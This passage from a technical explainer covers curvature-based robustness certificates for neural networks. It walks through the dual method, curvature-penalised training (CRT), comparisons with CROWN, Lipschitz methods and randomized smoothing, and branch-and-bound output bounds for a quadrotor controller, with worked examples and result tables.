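The function d is concave and its slope at η is f(x_η), so bisection can find the multiplier that gives the best bound, raising η when f(x_η) is positive and lowering it when f(x_η) is negative. The table shows four multipliers in the tanh example, where the allowed range with K ≈ 1.54 is 0 to about 0.65.

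| η | Margin at x_η | Distance from x₀ to x_η | Certified distance √(2d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.160 | 0.187 |
| 0.117 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 0.15 | −0.089 | 0.244 | 0.181 |

In the third row, x_η is on the decision boundary. When f(x_η) = 0, the distance to x_η equals √(2d), which is a lower bound on the shortest distance to the boundary, so no boundary point is closer than x_η.

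If the margin at x_η is still positive at the largest allowed η, bisection ends there, and the certified distance is

√(‖x_η − x₀‖² + 2η f(x_η)).

Singla and Feizi define their certificate as ‖x_η − x₀‖ alone, which is valid but can be far too small. In the softplus example it is about 0.0002, while the full expression gives 0.71. Their measured radii fit the full expression better. At η = 1/K, the distance from x₀ to x_η is ‖∇f(x_η)‖/K. With K around 340,000, the gradient norm would have to be about 1,500 for this distance to equal the mean radius of 0.0045 that they report for an ordinary four-layer network.

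For the same K, the full expression never gives a smaller radius than the closed formula. Replacing f(x) in the definition of d with its Taylor lower bound can only lower the minimum, and maximising the result over η gives half the square of the closed-form radius. In the tanh example, with the global K used for both, the closed formula gives 0.176 and the dual method gives the true distance.

| Method | Hessian or slope bound | Result |
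|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | L = 2 | at least 0.150 |
| closed formula | K = 1.54, global | at least 0.176 |
| lower quadratic | N on the ball of radius 0.2 | at least 0.185 |
| dual method | K = 1.54, global | exactly 0.189 |
| upper quadratic | M on the ball of radius 0.2 | at most 0.193 |
| attack certificate | K = 1.54, global | at most 0.213 |

(These values are rounded to the nearest thousandth. A proof would round the lower limits down and the upper limits up.)

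The dual method takes more computing time because it needs a new gradient at every step of every inner minimisation, while the closed formula needs only one gradient per rival class once K is known. Stopping an inner minimisation early also gives a value slightly above the true d(η), which would make the certificate slightly too large. When η < 1/K, the value is too high by at most e²/(2(1 − ηK)), where e is the length of the minimised expression's gradient at the stopping point, so we can subtract that amount to correct for the error.

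### How often the dual method is exact

If x* is the nearest boundary point, its multiplier is the distance to x* divided by ‖∇f(x*)‖. Bisection reaches it if it lies below 1/K, so the method is exact when

distance < ‖∇f(x*)‖ / K.

The method works best when the input is close to the boundary, K is small, and the margin is still falling steeply at the boundary. In the softplus example, the right-hand side is 0.49 but the distance is 1.5, so the method can't find the boundary.

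Singla and Feizi counted how often the method reached the boundary on MNIST test images, always using the class with the second-highest score as the rival. The table covers sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, trained with and without the penalty on K.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Exact, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Exact, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 98.77% | 2.24% | 98.30% | 44.17% |
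| 3 layers | 98.52% | 0.12% | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 layers | 98.22% | 0.01% | 95.24% | 19.53% |

The program can confirm that a result is exact after the optimization by checking that the margin at x_η is zero, up to rounding. If it is, x_η is the nearest point on the boundary with that one rival class, but the boundary with another class may be closer.

Singla and Feizi also solve a related problem in which the radius ρ is fixed and the goal is to find the lowest margin in the ball. Here the method minimises

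f(x) + ½η(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²),

which is convex when η ≥ k. If the minimum for the best η lies exactly at distance ρ, no point in the ball has a lower margin. That settles whether the rival can win anywhere in the ball. If the lowest margin is positive, the whole ball is safe, and if it is negative, the program has found a misclassified input.

At ρ = 0.5, this succeeded for every input on all three penalised networks. On the ordinary networks, it succeeded for 5.05% of inputs with two layers and for none with three or four. For the penalised networks, the fixed-radius problem is easier than finding the distance to the boundary, because many inputs lie much further than 0.5 from it and the condition for exactness becomes harder to meet as the distance grows. For these networks, one could therefore compute exactly the share of images that withstand every change up to 0.5 towards the runner-up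 class, with no gap between proven and attacked accuracy.

Exact certification remains hard in general despite these results. Verifying robustness in a ball is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Singla and Feizi caution in the published version of their paper that finding the most damaging input change is also hard in the worst case for smooth networks. Approximating a ReLU network with a sharp softplus does not avoid the difficulty, because K grows as the softplus sharpens, which shrinks the range of allowed multipliers towards zero.

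### Local bounds in the dual method

The dual method can also use a bound that holds only in a ball of radius R around x₀. The expression is then convex only inside that ball, so the program must constrain x to it. Any boundary point inside the ball is at least √(2d) from x₀, and any other boundary point is at least R away. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of √(2d) and R.

Local bounds allow a wider range of multipliers, which raised the mean radius of the ordinary two-layer sigmoid network in the section on matrix bounds. Singla and Feizi found a similar gain of about 17%, from 1.001 to 1.174, for a network trained adversarially without the penalty. The share of test images certified to a radius of 0.5 rose only from 95.04% to 95.31%, because most images already had a larger radius.

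### Measured radii against CROWN

On the same kind of network, Singla and Feizi compared the dual method with CROWN. The table gives mean certified radii over 150 random, correctly classified MNIST images, again against the runner-up class only. (The Singla and Feizi preprint prints one row for three layers twice, so the values here come from the published version.)

| Network | Training | CROWN | Curvature |
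|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 layers | penalty on K | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 2 layers | penalty and adversarial | 0.431 | 1.547 |
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 layers | penalty on K | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 3 layers | penalty and adversarial | 0.396 | 1.241 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 layers | penalty on K | 0.406 | 1.053 |
| 4 layers | penalty and adversarial | 0.403 | 1.062 |

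The first row is the best evidence for curvature certificates, because nothing in the training favoured them. The mean radius is 71% larger than CROWN's. It differs slightly from the 0.501 given for the same type of network in the section on matrix bounds, perhaps because the image samples were different. For two layers, the method can use the eigenvalues of M and N, which give a much tighter bound than the one for deep networks.

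The order reverses for deeper networks with ordinary training, where CROWN's mean radius is over three times the curvature method's with three layers and over forty times with four. The curvature method certified none of the test images at a radius of 0.5 on either network. The cause is the size of K rather than the dual method, because K limits the multipliers that the dual method can use.

On the penalised networks, the curvature certificate gives radii two to four times as large as CROWN's. This comparison favours the curvature certificate, because training lowered the number it depends on, while none of the nine networks was trained for tight CROWN bounds. The comparison also uses the 2018 version of CROWN, so the ratios in the table don't carry over to current tools such as α,β-CROWN.

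### When the limit is on each pixel

So far we have measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length. Many robustness tests instead limit the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. The closed formula still works for general ℓp norms, as Entesari and colleagues show, but ‖g‖ and K need new definitions.

If no coordinate changes by more than r, the linear term lowers the margin by at most r times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, written ‖g‖₁. For the quadratic term we need a number K∞ such that |δᵀH(x)δ| ≤ K∞r² for every such change δ. The certified radius is then

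(−‖g‖₁ + √(‖g‖₁² + 2K∞f)) / K∞.

The attack certificate changes in the same way, with every pixel moving by r against the sign of its gradient entry. The constant in a Lipschitz certificate must be the maximum of ‖∇f‖₁, consistent with the general-norm result that Brau and colleagues describe.

A change of at most r per pixel has Euclidean length at most r√n for n pixels, so K∞ = nK is always valid. For an MNIST image, this multiplies the curvature bound by 784. The formula still gives a radius at least as large as the Euclidean radius divided by √n, the radius we would get by enclosing the box in a ball. It often gives a larger one, because it uses the exact ‖g‖₁ rather than its upper bound √n‖g‖.

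In the tanh example, ‖g‖₁ is 1.573 and K∞ is 2 × 1.54 = 3.08, which gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.164. The Lipschitz certificate gives 0.150, and dividing the Euclidean radius of 0.176 by √2 gives 0.124. The true ℓ∞ distance is 0.168, reached by lowering both coordinates equally.

With many inputs, computing K∞ directly can give a much tighter bound than multiplying K by n. For a single neuron with weights w, K∞ is the largest |σ''| times (Σ|wᵢ|)², while nK is the largest |σ''| times n Σwᵢ². The two are equal when all weights have the same absolute value, and K∞ is n times smaller when only one weight is nonzero.

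The composition rule can supply K∞ for deep networks, but the version that Entesari and colleagues print for general norms needs a correction. For ℓ∞ changes, it uses the matrix norm induced by ℓ1 to measure the Jacobians. For a network with one output, that norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, but the certificate requires the sum of the absolute entries. For one tanh neuron with n input weights of 1 and an output weight of 1, the printed layer formula gives 0.77n, but the correct K∞ is 0.77n². Using the matrix norm induced by ℓ∞ throughout fixes this. The experiments use only the Euclidean case, where the two norms coincide.

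The dual method is harder to extend to the ℓ∞ norm. It works in the Euclidean case because ½‖x − x₀‖² curves upward equally in every direction and can outweigh any downward curvature of ηf. The squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so it is flat with respect to small changes in all the others. If f curves downward in one of those pixels, the sum is not convex for any η > 0, however small K is. Dividing the Euclidean radius by √n still gives a certified ℓ∞ radius, but the nearest boundary point in the Euclidean norm need not be the nearest in the ℓ∞ norm.

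## Training networks to have a small curvature bound

K is usually too large for a useful certificate on a deep network trained in the ordinary way, because nothing in the training keeps it small. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It depends only on the scores at the training images, so two networks with the same scores on those images have the same loss, even if one has a K thousands of times larger. Adding K to the loss gives the network with the smaller K a lower loss, which steers training toward networks with a small K.

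### The penalty and its gradient

For a training image with correct class y and runner-up class t, Singla and Feizi minimise

cross-entropy + γ K(W, y, t),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. K comes from the weights through absolute values, matrix products, maxima and spectral norms, so gradient descent can lower it like any other term. Standard software libraries lacked only the gradient of a spectral norm, which Singla and Feizi added themselves.

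To derive the gradient of ‖W‖, let v be the unit vector that W stretches most and u the unit vector in the direction of Wv, so that Wv = ‖W‖u. If the weights change by a small matrix E, the norm changes by about uᵀEv. The gradient is therefore uvᵀ, and the derivative with respect to the weight in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. For the earlier matrix that doubles one coordinate and halves the other, u = v = (1, 0). The gradient is 1 for the weight that doubles and 0 for all the others, so a training step to reduce the norm shrinks only the largest stretch.

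Power iteration computes u and v. The weights change little in one training step, so the program can run just one iteration, starting from the previous step's vectors.

Power iteration gives a value slightly below the true spectral norm, which does little harm during training. The final certificate needs an upper bound, and for this Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix G with GᵀG. Each round squares the spectral norm, so after k rounds, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm k times gives an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the doubling and halving matrix, whose spectral norm is 2, the bound is 2.062 before the first round and 2.002 after it.

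Such errors can produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code of a Lipschitz-based certifier that allowed it to certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

Training can lower the penalty on K by scaling down all the scores, which leaves every certified radius unchanged, although cross-entropy counteracts this because smaller scores mean less confident predictions. Entesari and colleagues describe an alternative that adds a decreasing function of the certified radius r, such as e⁻ʳ, to the loss for each correctly classified image. Rescaling the scores cannot lower that term, but it requires a separate radius calculation for every image, so they penalise K instead.

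### Adding worst-case inputs

Singla and Feizi's full method, Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT), keeps the penalty and also replaces each training image x₀ with the input in a surrounding ball that has the lowest margin. It searches for that input with the fixed-radius form of the dual method. For each multiplier η, it repeats the update

x ← (Kx + ηx₀ − ∇f(x)) / (K + η).

Each update minimises a quadratic function that lies above the objective and touches it at the current x, so the objective never increases and no step size needs tuning. The published algorithm tries up to 30 multipliers with up to 20 updates each, so it may compute up to 600 gradients per image.

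This search, unlike an ordinary attack such as PGD, can prove that it has found the worst input for the rival class. It does so more often as K falls, so the penalty also improves the search.

The table gives results for sigmoid networks on MNIST with γ = 0.01. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least 0.5.

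| Network | Ordinary | Penalty only | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 98.37%, 54.17% | 98.08%, 83.53% | 98.57%, 95.59% |
| 3 layers | 98.37%, 0.00% | 97.71%, 88.33% | 97.23%, 94.99% |
| 4 layers | 98.39%, 0.00% | 97.41%, 89.61% | 97.83%, 93.41% |

With three or four layers, the penalty alone produces most of the improvement and lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. The penalty matters less with two layers, since CRT without it already certified about 95% of images.

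### Certified accuracy at a larger radius

Singla and Feizi also compared CRT with two other certified training methods, COAP and CROWN-IBP, at a radius of 1.58. A change of that size can turn two MNIST pixels from black to white, or alter all 784 pixels by 0.056 each. COAP trains on a convex set that encloses every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball. CROWN-IBP combines interval propagation with CROWN's linear bounds. The table shows softplus networks trained with CRT and, for each depth, the COAP or CROWN-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy.

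| Data set | Layers | CRT accuracy | CRT certified | Baseline accuracy | Baseline certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| MNIST | 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 80.31% | 54.39% | 70.73% | 48.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 78.39% | 53.4% | 70.79% | 48.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 75.61% | 49.6% | 70.21% | 48.08% |

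CRT has higher certified and ordinary accuracy in every row, but its lead shrinks as the networks get deeper. Deeper networks also needed a stronger penalty, with γ rising from 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.07. Compared with the ordinary sigmoid networks above, the four-layer network lost almost three points of accuracy on MNIST, while the two-layer network lost none.

The CRT figures again cover only the runner-up class, and including the other classes could only lower them. The baselines were also not the strongest possible. The convolutional network trained with LipLT, described earlier, later reached 63.37% on MNIST at the same radius using only Lipschitz constants.

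### Convolutional and 1-Lipschitz networks

Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of that comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it. Entesari and colleagues could use convolutional networks, since their composition rule handles convolutions efficiently. They penalised the resulting K and used a variant of cross-entropy that encourages larger margins.

The table compares three kinds of network. The first has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, the second has six fully connected layers, and the third uses SLL layers, which are residual layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. CRM is the LipLT-based training method of Fazlyab and colleagues. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three radii.

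| Network | Training | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional | curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected | ordinary | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected | curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
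| 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty beats CRM at every radius, but the two methods also use different losses, so K may not account for the whole difference. The penalty's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the architecture. Compared with ordinary training, the convolutional network lost almost 19 points of accuracy, while the fully connected one lost none. This removed the entire advantage that convolutions normally have on this data set.

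For the 1-Lipschitz network, the penalty adds 1.6 points at the smallest radius and 5.1 points at the largest, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Lipschitz methods have since far surpassed these results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest deterministic certified accuracies for Euclidean changes in its comparison with earlier methods. Its certificate is the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant and doesn't use curvature. The certificate of BRONet, the strongest 2025 method in the comparison, doesn't use curvature either.

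The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The last column is for training with additional images produced by a diffusion model.

| Method | Parameters | Certified | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty, fully connected | 4 million | 52.09% | |
| SLL, small | 1 million | 45.0% | |
| SLL, large | 236 million | 64.8% | |
| BRONet | 68 million | 70.6% | 78.3% |
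| LipNeXt | 256 million | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | | 81.7% |

Much of the gap comes from scale. SLL gains almost 20 points from its small version to its large one. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Entesari and colleagues report has only 4 million parameters, so the table doesn't show what a curvature penalty could achieve at the size of LipNeXt. More data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

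LipNeXt avoids most of the slack in the product of norms by construction. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and a product of them has norm exactly 1. The network mixes information between neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position, which also preserves lengths. Its activation replaces some entries with their absolute values. The absolute value is not differentiable at zero, so a Hessian-based certificate would not apply to the network.

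The design scales to ImageNet, where a network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separately trained network of the same size reached 22.4% at a radius of 1.

### Penalising an estimate of the curvature

All the percentages so far come from proofs, so they are lower bounds on the share of images that withstand every change of the given size (against the rivals covered). Other work on curvature measures accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed.

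Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called CURE, which penalises an estimate of the Hessian at each training image. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, explain that the estimate comes from differences between gradients. For a small step h along a direction z,

H(x)z ≈ (∇f(x + hz) − ∇f(x)) / h,

so the program never has to form the Hessian. Singla and Feizi describe the resulting networks as about as robust to attacks as adversarially trained ones.

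This is evidence that flatter networks are harder to attack, but it does not give a certificate. The penalty applies only very close to the training images, and the Hessian can be far larger a short distance away, as in the softplus example from the first section. Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large at test images as at training images, so norms that are small at training images may not be small even at ordinary new inputs.

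### Low-curvature architectures

Srinivas and colleagues tried to lower curvature everywhere rather than only at the training images. They divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm to get a normalised curvature, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. They then bound this ratio by a sum over layers, much like the bounds on K, and build networks from three components that limit its terms:

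- the centred softplus described earlier, with a trainable sharpness β;
- linear and convolutional layers with spectral norm 1;
- batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs, with a trainable cap on its Lipschitz constant.

Training penalises the sharpness values and the logarithms of the caps rather than the bound itself, which contains a product of the caps and grows exponentially with depth.

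A proven limit C on the normalised curvature could give a certificate. If ‖H‖ ≤ C‖∇f‖ everywhere, the gradient can grow at most exponentially, to ‖g‖eᶜʳ at distance r, where g is the gradient at x₀. The margin then stays positive up to

r = log(1 + C f(x₀)/‖g‖) / C.

In the softplus example, C = 8 and the formula certifies a distance of 1.17, compared with 0.71 using the constant K and a true distance of 1.5. The formula works well here because the function is almost flat at x₀ and steepens exponentially. But C is infinite for any function with a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is nonzero, such as an ordinary maximum.

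Srinivas and colleagues tested robustness only with attacks. The table shows averages over CIFAR-100 test images for an 18-layer residual network. The gradient and normalised curvature are of the loss rather than the margin. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.2.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
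| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Reducing the normalised curvature to about a quarter hardly improved robustness while the gradient stayed steep. Penalising the gradient helped far more, and adding the low-curvature design to that penalty improved robustness by another 4.6 points. These results fit the closed formula for the certified radius, in which a steep gradient limits the radius however small K is. The combined method was nearly as robust as adversarial training and took about 350 seconds per pass through the training data, while adversarial training took about 500.

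Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the output can change, and this bound is smaller when the curvature is lower. They conclude that low curvature is necessary for robustness, but the proof shows only that it helps. A function can be robust with high curvature. For example, the margin 1 + 0.001 sin(1000x) never falls below 0.999, although its second derivative reaches 1,000.

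### Choosing the activation

Yu and colleagues adversarially trained networks with softplus, SiLU and the next function in their recursion, varying the sharpness. Accuracy under attack was highest when the largest |σ''| was between 4 and 10, which for softplus corresponds to a sharpness β of 16 to 40. They therefore recommend this range, although every term in the bounds on K is proportional to the largest |σ''|, which suggests choosing an activation where it is small.

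On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, the three activations reached 54.5% to 54.8% accuracy under attack when the largest |σ''| was 7. GELU reached 51.7% and ReLU 51.4%. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The best range for the largest |σ''| was similar for a wider network, for CIFAR-100 and for two other methods of adversarial training. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

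These results don't contradict the bounds on K, because Yu and colleagues did not compute certificates. Their explanation also concerns a different Hessian, that of the loss with respect to the parameters. Suppose a hidden neuron has input weights w and output weight v. The second derivative of the output with respect to the weight wₐ is vσ''(z)xₐ², while that with respect to the input xₐ is vσ''(z)wₐ². Both contain σ'', but bounding one does not bound the other. Yu and colleagues argue that a moderate σ'' leads training to a flatter region of the loss, where networks tend to generalise better. Their measurements on networks trained without attacks are consistent with this.

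Their general formula for deep networks contains an error. When several paths connect two neurons, it adds the squares of the path strengths instead of squaring their sum. The two expressions differ for networks with three or more hidden layers.

The largest |σ''| also does not determine how sharply a network can curve. Replacing σ(z) with σ(βz)/β has the same effect as multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by β and dividing its output weights by β. The same function can therefore be written with a small σ'' and large weights or the reverse, and K is the same in both cases. The experiments show that some sharpness values lead training to more robust weights, but only the trained network's K matters for a certificate.

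### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing limits curvature without constraining the weights. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with a base network, and returns the most common class. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and let p(x) be the probability that the base network assigns a noisy copy of x to the correct class. The smoothed classifier is correct at x whenever p(x) > ½.

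Singla and Feizi prove that smoothing bounds the curvature, and a short calculation gives the best constant. Let c be 1 where the base network chooses the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Along any unit direction, the second derivative of p is

E[c · (t² − 1)] / τ²,

where E is the average over the noise and t is the component of the noise in that direction, divided by τ. The factor t² − 1 is positive when |t| > 1 and negative when |t| < 1. The average is therefore largest if c = 1 exactly where |t| > 1, and smallest if c = 1 exactly where |t| < 1. These two cases give ±0.484, so p has the curvature bound K = 0.484/τ². This holds for every base network, even one with ReLU activations.

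The standard smoothing certificate, which Brau and colleagues explain as a Lipschitz certificate, doesn't use this bound. Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, has Lipschitz constant 1/τ, which certifies a radius of τΦ⁻¹(p). No larger radius is valid if only p is known, because Φ⁻¹(p) falls at exactly the rate 1/τ when the base network's decision boundary is flat.

In that worst case, the gradient of p has length φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/τ, where φ is the normal density. If the actual gradient is shorter, the boundary cannot be a single plane and the certified radius can be larger. In 2020, Mohapatra et al. and Levine et al. developed certificates that use the gradient.

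The possible gain is largest when the gradient is zero. In that case, the worst base network outputs the correct class only between two parallel planes equidistant from x. The table compares the standard radius with the radii for a zero gradient, first from the closed formula with K = 0.484/τ² and then from the exact worst case.

| p | Standard | Closed formula, zero gradient | Exact, zero gradient |
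|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25τ | 0.64τ | 0.68τ |
| 0.9 | 1.28τ | 1.29τ | 1.64τ |
| 0.99 | 2.33τ | 1.42τ | 2.58τ |

The gradient helps most when p is close to ½, where the radii are small anyway. At p = 0.99, even a zero gradient increases the radius by only 11%. At p = 0.9, a gradient half as long as the maximum raises the exact radius to about 1.43τ, a gain of 12%. The closed formula is worse than the standard certificate at p = 0.99 because K has to bound the largest curvature that p could have at any point.

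A program also has to estimate the gradient from random samples. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.9 and 100,000 noisy copies, a straightforward estimate has an error of about 0.05/τ, while the gradient's norm is at most 0.18/τ. A valid certificate must allow for that error, which reduces the gain further.

Smoothing certificates hold only with high probability, apply to the smoothed classifier rather than the base network, and need many evaluations for each image. Singla and Feizi report that CRT networks with two and three layers achieve higher certified accuracy than smoothing, but they caution that deterministic and probabilistic certificates are not directly comparable.

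## Output ranges over larger regions

A certified radius is computed for a single input. For a network that controls a machine, the region of inputs is instead fixed in advance, and we need a set that contains every output the network can produce there. This region is often too large for a single Taylor bound, so a program splits it into pieces and bounds the output on each one.

### From a controller to a maximisation problem

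Sharifi and Fazlyab test their method on the drone controller mentioned earlier, a tanh network π that steers a simplified quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). The drone's state x has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. Every 0.1 seconds, π computes three control inputs from x. The next state is Ax + Bπ(x) + d, where A, B and d describe the physics. The network imitates a slower controller that flies towards the origin while avoiding two spherical obstacles.

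To prove that the drone avoids both obstacles, we start with a box of initial states and enclose all possible next states. For any direction c, the maximum over the box of

J(x) = cᵀ(Ax + Bπ(x) + d)

defines a plane that no next state can cross. Planes in several directions enclose the next states in a polyhedron, which becomes the starting set for the next step. Ten steps cover one second of flight. Any overestimate enlarges the starting set for every later step, so loose bounds quickly become useless.

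The terms Ax and d don't affect the Hessian of J, so K depends only on cᵀBπ(x).

### Upper bounds for a ball and a box

Let J₀ and g be the value and gradient of J at the centre of the region. J has Lipschitz constant L and curvature bound K. A box has half-width dᵢ in coordinate i, so ‖d‖ is half its diagonal.

| Region | Lipschitz bound | Curvature bound |
|---|---|---|
| ball of radius ε | J₀ + Lε | J₀ + ‖g‖ε + ½Kε² |
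| box | J₀ + L‖d‖ | J₀ + Σ dᵢ\|gᵢ\| + ½K‖d‖² |

On a ball, the curvature bound is the smaller one when

ε < 2(L − ‖g‖) / K.

For the earlier margin f(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 at (0.5, 0), this limit is about 0.55. On the ball of radius 0.2, the Lipschitz bound is 0.70 and the earlier bound from K is 0.645.

If all n half-widths equal ε, then ‖d‖ = √n ε. Compared with a ball of radius ε, the Lipschitz term is √n times larger and the quadratic term is n times larger (6 times for the quadrotor). Sharifi and Fazlyab's limit for a box uses a different L, which bounds the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With this L, the curvature bound is smaller than the Lipschitz bound for half-widths below 2(L − Σ|gᵢ|)/(nK).

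### Why splitting favours curvature

Suppose we want every box's upper bound to be within a tolerance τ of the true maximum in that box. The Lipschitz bound can be too high by L‖d‖, so the half-diagonal must shrink to about τ/L. The curvature bound is too high by at most K‖d‖², because J is at least J₀ + Σ dᵢ|gᵢ| − ½K‖d‖² at the corner whose offsets from the center have the same signs as the gradient. A half-diagonal of √(τ/K) is therefore enough.

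For a cube with sides of length 1, cut into equal smaller cubes, this takes about (√n L/2τ)ⁿ pieces with the Lipschitz bound and (nK/4τ)^(n/2) with the curvature bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves the same growth rates for a program that repeatedly cuts boxes in half. With L = 2, K = 1.54 and τ = 0.01, the Lipschitz bound requires 20,000 pieces for two inputs and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for six. The curvature bound requires 77 pieces for two inputs and about 12 million for six. With six inputs, making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the Lipschitz count by a million and the curvature count by a thousand.

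### The branch-and-bound loop

These counts are worst cases, because a program doesn't have to split every part of the region equally finely. Sharifi and Fazlyab's loop works as follows:

1. Keep a list of boxes that together cover the region, each with an upper bound on J. Also keep a lower bound on the overall maximum, such as the largest value of J found so far.
2. Take the box with the highest upper bound and cut it in half.
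3. For each half, compute both the Lipschitz and the curvature bound and keep the smaller one. Raise the lower bound if the half contains a larger value.
4. Stop when the highest upper bound exceeds the lower bound by no more than the tolerance.

A box whose upper bound is below the lower bound cannot contain the maximum, so the program can discard it.

For example, a system whose state is a single number x, with the controller −tanh(2x), has the next state J(x) = x − tanh(2x), for which L = 1 and K ≈ 3.08. To find the maximum of J for x between −1 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.01, we use the values of J at the centres of the pieces as lower bounds on the maximum.

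| Half-width | Pieces bounded | Highest upper bound | Largest value found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.727 | 0.261 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.452 | 0.261 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.309 | 0.261 |
| 0.0625 | 4 | 0.273 | 0.266 |

The true maximum is about 0.2664, at x ≈ −0.44. On the whole interval, the curvature bound is 2.54, much worse than the Lipschitz bound of 1, because the slope at the centre is −1. On the smallest pieces, the curvature bound is at most 0.273, while the Lipschitz bound would be as high as 0.329. The loop bounds 13 pieces, compared with 35 if it uses only the Lipschitz bound. At a tolerance of 0.001, it bounds 23 pieces, compared with more than 100 using only the Lipschitz bound.

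Lower bounds also affect how quickly the loop finishes. Sharifi and Fazlyab get one by evaluating J after a step from the centre along the gradient, going no further than the edge of the box. For a small square with gradient (1, ½), a step to the edge raises J by about 1.25 times the half-width, while a step to the best corner raises it by about 1.5 times. Evaluating J at that corner would therefore give a better lower bound for small boxes.

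With several inputs, the program must also choose which side to cut. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared two rules on a double integrator, a system whose state is a position and a velocity. Cutting the longest side took 679 branches and 0.52 seconds. Trying every side and keeping the best took 714 branches and 1.74 seconds.

### Results on the two controllers

The table gives results for the quadrotor at a tolerance of 0.01. ReachLipBnB is an earlier branch-and-bound method that uses only Lipschitz bounds. The curvature method also needs Lipschitz constants to compute K.

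| Method | Source of Lipschitz constants | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachLipBnB | LipSDP | 4.89 million | 679 s |
| Curvature | product of norms | 1.67 million | 711 s |
| Curvature | LipLT | 0.93 million | 386 s |
| Curvature | LipSDP | 0.46 million | 181 s |

Sharifi and Fazlyab mainly compare the first and third rows, which differ in both the bound and the source of the constants. LipSDP gives tighter constants than LipLT, so this comparison understates the benefit of curvature. When both methods use LipSDP, curvature reduces the number of branches by a factor of almost 11 and the time by a factor of 3.7. The time falls less because each branch takes about three times as long.

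LipSDP is worth its computing time when the search is long. On the quadrotor, it took 7.4 seconds and saved more than three minutes compared with LipLT. On the double integrator, it took 0.8 seconds and hardly reduced the number of branches, so the whole calculation took 1.36 seconds, compared with 0.53 with LipLT. ReachLipBnB took 0.95 seconds and 1,900 branches on the same problem, while the curvature method with LipLT needed about a third as many branches.

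In another quadrotor test, the curvature method proved that the drone avoids both obstacles for ten steps. ReachLipBnB ran out of memory under a limit of 20,000 active branches.

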